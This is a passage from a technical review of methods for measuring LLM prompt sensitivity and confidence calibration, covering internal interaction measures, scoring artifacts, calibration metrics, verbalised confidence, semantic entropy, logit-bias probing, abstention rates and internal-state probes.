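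The bound is only approximate, because it ignores terms that may be large when the states are far apart. A high bound also doesn't mean the probability changes much. Liu and Chu tested the explanation by replacing the state for one prompt with the state for the other. In Qwen1.5 4B, doing this a quarter of the way through the network reduced the average difference in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and doing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. But copying one prompt's state into the other's run should make the outputs more similar anyway, especially near the end of the network, so this is weak evidence about the cause of prompt sensitivity.

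They also found that the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit than the question did, in all but two small models. This doesn't show that the template matters more for the choice of answer, because a template that makes the model less likely to start its response with an answer letter can lower the logits of A, B, C and D equally, which leaves the log-odds between them unchanged.

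**The interaction measure** of Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, splits the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. It does this by masking words and running the model again. Suppose a question contains the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner. The log-odds of the correct answer are 2.0 with both words visible, 0.3 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4, the part of the score that depends on having both words together. For any set of words $S$, the general formula is

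$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the log-odds when only the words in $S'$ are visible. The measure compares the strongest interactions under two templates and averages their relative differences. A value of 0 means they are identical, and 2 means they all have opposite signs.

Qin and colleagues applied this to 50 open-weight models, using templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B v0.3. Larger models and models fine-tuned on instructions were less sensitive. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually reduced it most. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of it.

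In the cases Qin and colleagues examined, most of the strong interactions changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same. They see this as hidden instability, but some of the change may come from the calculation. An interaction among nine words combines 512 log-odds. If each of these shifts slightly and independently, the interaction typically changes by about 23 times as much as a single log-odds does. This could also help explain why interactions among many words appeared least stable.

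Both internal measures agree in direction with measures based on answers. Across the 50 models, higher interaction scores were associated with lower answer consistency. Liu and Chu's bound rose with PromptSensiScore within each model family, though each family had only two or three models. Answer consistency is better for ranking models because it works on closed models and requires far less computation. A nine-word question with four one-word options, for example, has 8,192 possible maskings for each template. The internal measures are more useful for investigating where in a model the sensitivity arises.

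### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Many early studies scored answers by comparing the likelihoods of the options or by matching text rigidly, and either method can fail under some prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these failures account for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested four small open-weight models and three closed ones on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge, a second language model that uses the question and the correct answer to judge whether the reply is correct.

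On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. One likely reason is that some templates asked for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, so the model would not begin its reply with the letter used for scoring.

The next table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models ranked in the same order under every template.

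| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open-weight models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column gives the fair comparison with likelihood scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the agreement, but only to 0.50. The last column is higher because it adds three closed models. On ARC-Challenge, these were clearly stronger than the other four, and a wide gap in ability makes models easier to rank. Hua and colleagues had no likelihood scores for the closed models, so the multiple-choice results can't show that likelihood scoring exaggerated those models' sensitivity.

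Sclar and colleagues had already found that measured sensitivity depends on the scoring method. When they made one small formatting change at a time, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points with text matching, compared with 11% when they ranked the options by probability. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues improved scoring without a judge by using a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rankings were as stable as the judge's.

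Hua and colleagues' evidence that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness is convincing for average scores but much weaker for individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for 73% of the questions overall but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. This is a strict test, since one different verdict out of 12 fails it. Even so, a user who rewords a hard question has a real chance of getting a different answer, and "minimal impact" understates that chance.

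A judge model can also be sensitive to its own prompt. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 differently worded instructions for judging open-ended answers, and the ranking of four models changed under 36% of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that none of the prompt features it examined, such as length, layout and assigned role, predicted how well different judge models agreed. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with people on most benchmarks, but it had the easier task of comparing each reply with a known answer. When no such answer exists, researchers should also try several judge prompts.

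### Whether closed models are more sensitive

Studies disagree on whether closed models are more sensitive to the prompt than open-weight ones. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread across 320 prompt formats of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama 2 70B. However, they scored GPT-3.5 by matching text and Llama by ranking probabilities, so the figures aren't comparable.

Zhuo and colleagues found the opposite on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had PromptSensiScores of 0.15 and 0.14, compared with 0.10 and 0.07 for Llama 3 8B and 70B. The closed models were also more accurate, which limited how high their scores could go. They reached 43% and 36% of the maximum possible at their accuracy, while both Llamas reached less than 20%. On the hardest problems, Llama 3 70B tended to fail under every prompt, but GPT-4o often succeeded under some. PromptSensiScore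 counts consistent failure as perfect stability, so part of GPT-4o's higher sensitivity came from solving problems that Llama 3 70B could not.

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested models that take images or video as well as text. Eight open-weight models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered multiple-choice questions posed with 61 kinds of prompt in 15 categories. For the two closed models, accuracy varied by more than the study's threshold (a standard deviation of 0.78 points) within every category. Most of the open-weight models exceeded that threshold in only six categories.

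The design doesn't support the conclusion that closed models are more sensitive to wording, because many of the prompts give different instructions. An instruction to act as a careless student who often makes mistakes cut the closed models' accuracy by about half relative to a simple baseline prompt. Other prompts include a statement that there is a 25% chance that the answer is A, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or a ban on any explanation. A model that follows such instructions should change its answers, so it will look less stable than one that ignores them. Ismithdeen and colleagues also attribute the difference to closed models following instructions more closely.

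Some categories do preserve the meaning, such as changing the option labels or adding spelling mistakes, and the closed models exceeded the threshold there too. But the threshold is low, and the study measured rerun noise only for the open-weight models, where the standard deviation was below 0.3 points. The closed models were run at temperature 0 on the assumption that their outputs would not vary, which hosted services don't guarantee. The closed models' results on these categories also conflict with the study's advice on prompting, which reports that bad grammar, typing errors and complex formatting lowered the accuracy of open-weight models but not of closed ones.

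## Measuring confidence and calibration from text alone

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. It states 90% confidence in 60 of the answers, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 22 of those (55%) are correct. The model is therefore overconfident at both levels. Measuring this requires only the model's text and an answer key, so the method works on any closed model.

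### Three metrics and what they miss

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

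**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a confidence of 50% on every answer gives 0.25. The example gives 0.226.

**AUROC**, called AUC earlier, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.61, a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

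The table compares these results with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as in the example | 0.11 | 0.226 | 0.61 |
| 75% and 55%, matching the accuracy of each group | 0 | 0.212 | 0.61 |
| 67% for every answer | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |

ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 67% of the time and always reports 67% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. AUROC does measure this separation, but it depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so correcting overconfidence without changing that order doesn't affect it.

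The Brier score reflects both properties, so a poor score could come from either or both. It also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that always gives its own accuracy as its confidence scores 0.22 if it is right 67% of the time and 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time. ECE tends to favour accurate models too, because a model that always sounds confident is less overconfident when it is usually right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) argues for controlling for accuracy because this can reverse the ranking of models. A study should report all three metrics along with accuracy.

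ECE can also hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose the 60 answers given at 90% include 30 about history, of which 29 are correct, and 30 about law, of which 16 are correct. The model is slightly underconfident about history and badly overconfident about law, but ECE uses only the overall accuracy of 75%. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) developed estimates of this variation, known as grouping loss, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*. They found substantial grouping loss in language models' answers, though less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

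### How bins and round numbers change the result

Using too few bins can hide miscalibration. In the opening example, a single bin would still give an ECE of 0.11 because the model is overconfident at both levels. But suppose 30 of the 40 answers given at 60% were correct. The model would then be 15 points underconfident at 60% and 15 points overconfident at the other level. Two bins would give an ECE of 0.15, while a single bin would give 0.03.

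Too many bins make a model look less calibrated than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence levels between 75% and 85%, spread evenly over ten narrow bins. With ten answers per bin, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers in the same bins, the average would be about 0.03. ECE values are therefore comparable only between studies with similar numbers of questions and the same bins.

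Models also tend to state confidence in round numbers. Papernotes' *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* summarises a 2026 paper in which stated probabilities took only 16 distinct values. Many of these values can fall on the edges of the bins used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model gives 85% for 50 answers, of which 47 are correct, and 90% for another 50, of which 40 are correct. If 90% falls in the same bin as 85%, the errors nearly cancel and the ECE is 0.005. If it falls in the next bin up, the ECE is 0.095.

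When a model uses only a few confidence values, it is simplest to give each value its own bin. The researcher should also publish the number of answers and the accuracy at each value, so that readers can calculate the ECE with other bins.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Verbalised confidence is the cheapest method:

1. **Ask for a number.** The model can give its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one reply. Alternatively, a second call can show the model its own answer and ask how likely it is to be correct, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* does. The second call costs more, but the request for a confidence level can't affect the answer.
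2. **Extract the number** and divide it by 100. Some replies contain no usable number. In Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, this happened in about 5–7% of replies from Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and almost never with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.
3. **Compare the numbers with the answer key**, and report how many replies had to be left out.

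The wording used to ask a model for its confidence matters, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several versions. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked for several candidate answers with a probability for each, such as 70% for "aab" and 20% for "ab", so that the model had to consider alternatives. They also tried turning phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) had the model reason step by step before giving its answer and confidence. A later method, the verbalised probability distribution (VPD), asks for several candidates plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%.

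Averaging the confidence from several replies usually gives a better measure. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) includes a version that combines ten calls with ten paraphrases of the prompt, so the result also reflects prompt sensitivity.

Wang and Zhang warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training rather than the model's knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat stated confidence as a measurement of the model's internal state, but it matters less when evaluating whether users can rely on the confidence levels they see.

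### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. If four of five replies are B, the answer is B with 80% confidence. Researchers can also calculate the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all five agree, 0.50 nats for a 4–1 split, and 1.61 nats when all five differ.

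Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested agreement between replies as a measure of confidence, using 130 prompts with five replies each. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77, because that model made few mistakes. Across the four models, agreement worked much better for formatting instructions (0.96) than for maths (0.68) or multiple-choice questions (0.66).

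The method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the agreement is 100% and the entropy is zero. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on every run, gives one fixed wrong answer to 12, and gives varying wrong answers to 8. Its answers are unanimous on 92 questions, but only 87% of those are correct, and agreement separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the 12 fixed errors would stay unanimous. On closed models with a fixed top-p, errors may look even more consistent, since the service removes unlikely alternatives before sampling.

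One remedy is to check the answer against a different model. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker second model added useful information. This check can't catch mistakes that both models make, and such shared mistakes are a real risk if the models learned from similar text.

### Semantic entropy

Exact matching works for letters and numbers but not for free text, where the same answer can take many forms. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) address this with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before it calculates the entropy:

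1. Ask the question several times, for example five.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with a natural language inference model, a small model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.
3. Put two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other.
4. Calculate the share $p_k$ of answers in each cluster and then the entropy:

$$U = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the five replies are "Mary Shelley" twice, "It was Mary Shelley", "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote it" and "Percy Shelley". Exact matching gives four different answers and an entropy of 1.33 nats. Clustering by meaning gives two answers, with shares of 80% and 20%, and an entropy of 0.50 nats.

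Because it estimates each cluster's probability by counting, this version needs no token probabilities.

The clustering can make mistakes. "Feynman was born in Queens" implies that he was born in New York City, but the reverse doesn't follow, so the rule treats two correct answers as a disagreement. Like simple agreement, semantic entropy fails when a model is consistently wrong.

Arana and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better than simple agreement, but their test couldn't have shown much difference. The answers were letters, numbers or pass/fail results, and the team clustered them by exact match, which made the two methods almost the same calculation.

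| Method | Calls per question | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the same reply | 1 | A rule for extracting the number |
| Confidence in a second call | 2 | A rule for extracting the number |
| Agreement among five answers | 5 | A rule for matching answers |
| Semantic entropy with five answers | 5, or 6 with a separate main answer | Up to 20 comparisons by a small inference model |
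| Average confidence over five replies | 5 | Rules for matching answers and extracting numbers |

At Claude Opus 5.5's price and 500 output tokens per reply, a study of 1,000 questions costs about $10 with one call per question and $50 with five.

### Which method works best

Wang and Zhang compared five categories of methods that need only text, 24 methods in all. Two categories use stated confidence and repeated sampling. Explanation-based methods examine the model's reasoning, multi-agent methods have several copies of a model discuss or argue about an answer, and hybrid methods combine several signals.

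They used two small open-weight Qwen3 models, the much larger open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, and one closed model, GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, three with open-ended questions and one, TruthfulQA, with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The table gives average results for some of the methods.

| Method | Category | Open-ended AUROC | Open-ended ECE | Multiple-choice AUROC | Multiple-choice ECE |
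|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then confidence, one reply | Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| VPD, one reply | Stated confidence | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| VPD, five replies | Stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | Sampling | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sampling | 0.78 | 0.15 | – | – |
| T3 | Explanation | – | – | 0.86 | 0.13 |
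| Collaborative calibration | Multi-agent | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| SteerConf | Hybrid | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| DiNCo | Hybrid | 0.82 | 0.13 | – | – |
| UF Calibration | Hybrid | – | – | 0.86 | 0.12 |

On open-ended questions, SteerConf had the highest AUROC and VPD with five replies had the lowest ECE. SteerConf asks for confidence under prompts that encourage more or less caution and checks whether the answers and confidence scores stay stable. DiNCo, which was close behind, lowers the confidence in an answer if the model also gives high confidence to competing answers. On multiple-choice questions, T3 had the highest AUROC. It has the model argue for every option before giving probabilities.

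The differences among the top methods are too small to show which is best. If a model gets 450 of 500 questions right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, because only 50 answers are wrong. A single VPD reply did about as well as semantic entropy, which took at least five calls, so comparing candidate answers seems to help more than repeating the question. The ECE values for semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT are less informative, because these methods' scores aren't probabilities and Wang and Zhang had to convert them using 50 extra questions per dataset.

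GPT-5-mini was an exception to these averages. Its best-calibrated method on open-ended questions was the simplest, a single reply with reasoning followed by a confidence level. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the model was right about 95% of the time and this method's ECE was 0.01. Averaging over five replies raised the ECE to 0.11, probably because a few differing answers lowered a confidence that had been about right. SteerConf raised it to 0.44, which Wang and Zhang attribute to the model following the most cautious prompt too closely.

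For a closed model, a reasonable starting point is to test one VPD reply and one plain confidence request per question on a few hundred questions. Five replies per question are worth paying for if they improve the AUROC on that sample. Comparisons between models should use the same method throughout, because changing the method can alter the ECE more than changing the model.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

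Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models, and that Qwen3 was much better calibrated with its thinking mode on than off. Models without reasoning training also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, so the benefit seems to come at least partly from the reasoning itself.

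A model can be better calibrated and still fail to recognise its mistakes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that stated confidence depends more on how firmly a model has settled on an answer than on whether the answer is right. This held for four reasoning models, including the closed Gemini Flash 3. Even so, in four of seven comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better than a measure based on log-probabilities. Asking a reasoning model for a numerical confidence rating may therefore work about as well as using its log-probabilities.

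Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning are a poor substitute for a numerical confidence estimate. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. Training models to reason made them express uncertainty more often, but these expressions were often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that long reasoning can make models overconfident, but their evidence is weak. They used 47 trick questions and could score only 574 replies from 1,368 calls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they tested at several reasoning lengths, the reported ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, which is the opposite of their claim. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. ECE can't be smaller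 than that gap, so the figures are inconsistent.

When the researcher asks for the model's confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns whether this particular answer is correct. A model that solves a problem in 60% of runs should report 60% confidence beforehand. Afterwards, a model that could recognise its errors would report high confidence in the successful runs and low confidence in the others. If a study mixes ratings taken before and after reasoning, researchers can mistake a difference in timing for a difference in calibration.

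### Testing hidden probabilities with logit bias

Some APIs have a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the service picks a token. Plaud and colleagues use it to measure the calibration of hidden token probabilities from text alone.

Suppose the model has to answer A if a statement is true and B if it is false, and the researcher wants to know whether the model gives A a probability of at least 80%. A probability of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the researcher subtracts 1.39 from A's logit and uses greedy decoding. If the model still answers A, then A's original probability was at least 80%. In practice, the researcher also adds 50 to the logits of both letters, which rules out all other tokens without changing the log-odds between the two.

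Repeating this with different thresholds would reveal the exact probability but would take several calls per statement. Plaud and colleagues need only one call per statement because they estimate calibration for the whole dataset. They randomly divide the statements into groups and test each group at a different threshold.

For example, suppose they want to check the bin from 80% to 90%:

- In a group of 1,000 statements tested at 80%, 500 pass, and 430 of those are true.
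- In another group of 1,000 tested at 90%, 300 pass, and 285 of those are true.
- The groups are random samples of the same dataset, so about 200 statements per 1,000 must lie between the thresholds, and about 145 of those are true.

The accuracy in the bin is about 73%, compared with a midpoint of 85%, so the model is overconfident there. Multiplying the bin's share of the statements by this gap gives 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, and the calibration error is the sum of these values over all the bins.

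The Brier score is even simpler to estimate. The researcher draws a random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 for each statement. A true statement that fails the test gets a penalty of $2(1-t)$, a false statement that passes gets a penalty of $2t$, and all other results get no penalty. The average penalty equals the Brier score, apart from sampling error.

Plaud and colleagues tested the logit-bias method on four open-weight models, whose real probabilities they could check. With one call per statement, it gave the closest estimate of the ECE in six of eight tests. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, the reference ECE was 0.145. The logit-bias estimate was off by 0.001, an estimate from eight sampled answers by 0.037, and one from verbalised confidence by 0.298. The last figure shows that verbalised confidence is a poor substitute for token probabilities in that model, but not which of the two better predicts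 correctness.

Cutting the method's mean squared error to a tenth takes roughly 300 times as many statements, compared with about 30 times as many when the probabilities are visible. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers, so Plaud and colleagues split each four-option MMLU question into four true-or-false statements, which changes the task. Response bias is another problem. Swapping the meanings of A and B changed the probability of "true" by an average of 23 percentage points in Mistral and 20 in Llama. Assigning the letters at random stops the bias from favouring "true" overall, but doesn't remove it from individual answers.

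The method works on few current closed models. Most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits, though OpenAI still documented the setting in August 2026, with values from −100 to 100. The method also needs greedy decoding and an answer without reasoning. That rules out GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, because users can't set the temperature on any of them.

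The smaller GPT-6 models with reasoning off are the most likely candidates. To check, a researcher can apply a bias of −100 to a token that the model normally produces and see whether the token disappears. Plaud and colleagues simulated a restricted service rather than testing a commercial one, so the first study to use the method on a closed model will also have to show that it works there.

### Abstention and the "hallucination rate"

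A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

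The "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions the model didn't get fully right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis published the figures for Claude and Gemini in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

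| Closed model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |

The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it usually guessed instead of declining, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. Results from the test's launch in 2025 show the difference. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 56% of the answers GPT-5 attempted were wrong, compared with about 58% for Haiku. Haiku's lower hallucination rate came from attempting far fewer questions, and the answers it did give were no more reliable.

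The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A model that gives 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers everything, its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, however poor its judgement.

Answering everything could be the right choice for the calibrated model. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt omits this scoring rule and requests only answers the model is "confident" about, so some of the difference between models may come from how they interpret that word.

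Researchers can test calibration by letting a model abstain and telling it the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, and at a penalty of 9 at least 90% of its answers should be correct.

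## Measuring confidence with token probabilities and internal states

A researcher with access to log-probabilities can compute a confidence score from a single answer, without asking the model to state its confidence. With access to the weights, the researcher can also compute a score from the model's internal states. Both approaches reduce the number of model calls, but in several comparisons, methods that need only the model's text output have worked as well or better.

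### Sequence probability

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. It costs nothing beyond the answer itself. Its weakness is that every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers look doubtful even when the model knows the fact. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

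$$c = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right) = P(\text{answer})^{1/n}$$

This creates the opposite problem, because one doubtful token disappears among many safe ones. Suppose the question is again who wrote *Frankenstein*:

| Answer | Sequence probability | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|
| A single token with probability 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A 20-token sentence, each token at 0.95 because several phrasings are possible | 0.36 | 0.95 |
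| A 20-token sentence, with the author's name at 0.3 and the other tokens at 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The model has learned who the author is in the second row and is guessing in the third, but neither score clearly separates the two rows. It is safer to ask for the shortest possible answer, or to score only the tokens that contain the fact.

### The probability that an answer is true

Another way to avoid the length problem is to measure confidence from the probability of a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of "True" as the confidence score, which they call P(True).

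They tested this on Anthropic's own models, with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, maths, code and story completion. Larger models judged their answers better. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, perhaps because it then had alternatives to compare. Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging someone else's, since models tend to rate their own as more plausible.

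A researcher using P(True) should compare the log-probabilities of "True" and "False". In the MMLU tests reported in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the probability of "True" alone did no better than chance. If a closed model doesn't provide log-probabilities, the nearest substitute is to ask it for a confidence level in a second call.

### Probes on internal states

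A probe reads confidence from the internal state $h$ at one layer and one token. It is usually a logistic regression, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ learned from examples:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

To train a probe, the researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the internal states, labels each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fits the probe to those labels. The researcher must set aside some questions for choosing which layer to use and others for the final test. Labeling takes the most work, and the resulting probe is specific to the subjects in the training set.

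Kadavath and colleagues found the same limit with a related method. They added an extra output to a model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of the model's sampled answers that would be correct. After training on trivia, the predictions still helped to pick out the arithmetic, code and story-completion questions that the model could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. A classifier may learn signs of difficulty that apply to only one subject, such as obscure names, which make trivia questions hard but don't help predict whether a model can do a long sum.

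Such a classifier may also learn which questions are hard for any model, rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. The predictions therefore partly reflect what the particular model knows.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed the need for an answer key by training the probe to predict semantic entropy:

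1. Generate one answer to each training question with greedy decoding and save the internal states.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
3. Label each question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that minimises the squared differences from the average within each group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved state.

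Once the probe is trained, each new question needs only one pass through the model. The probe can use the model's internal state at the last token of the answer, or at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Kossen and colleagues found information about semantic entropy at both positions.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal states, using Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models and four sets of questions, one of them biomedical. On tasks that were not in the training data, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness. They did not perform as well as methods that sample ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict from internal states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

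The drawback is that a wrong answer the model gives every time gets the label "low", so the probe learns to treat the error as certain. A probe trained on correctness might catch the error, because its label for that answer is "wrong".

| Method | Access | Extra work for each new question | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Log-probabilities of the answer | None | None |
| P(True) | Log-probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short call | None, but worked examples help |
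| Correctness probe | Weights | Almost none | Questions with marked answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | Weights | Almost none | Questions with ten sampled answers each |

A semantic entropy probe saves money only if the researcher uses it on enough questions. Training it on 1,000 questions takes 10,000 extra answers, the same as measuring semantic entropy directly on 1,000 new questions. For a single study of 500 questions, direct sampling is cheaper and more accurate. The probe makes sense for monitoring a model that answers thousands of questions a day.

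Probes may be more useful for reasoning models. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt comes before any reasoning trace, so a probe on that state might predict how much the answers would vary across traces without sampling them. Kossen and colleagues asked only for brief answers or single sentences, so predicting variation across reasoning traces would need a separate test.

### Token probabilities against stated confidence and hedging

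To find out whether the extra access pays, a study has to apply several methods to the same model. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, did this for 80 closed and open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. Their prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure. Each reply then provided up to three scores:

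- **Token probability**, the per-token average over the reply.
- **Stated confidence**, the number the model gave.
- **Hedging**, a rating of how certain the reply sounded. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, gave this rating after the researchers had removed the number.

Hedging did best on average, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE, but the results differed greatly between models. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the ECE.

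| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.17 |
| Grok 3 | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.18 |
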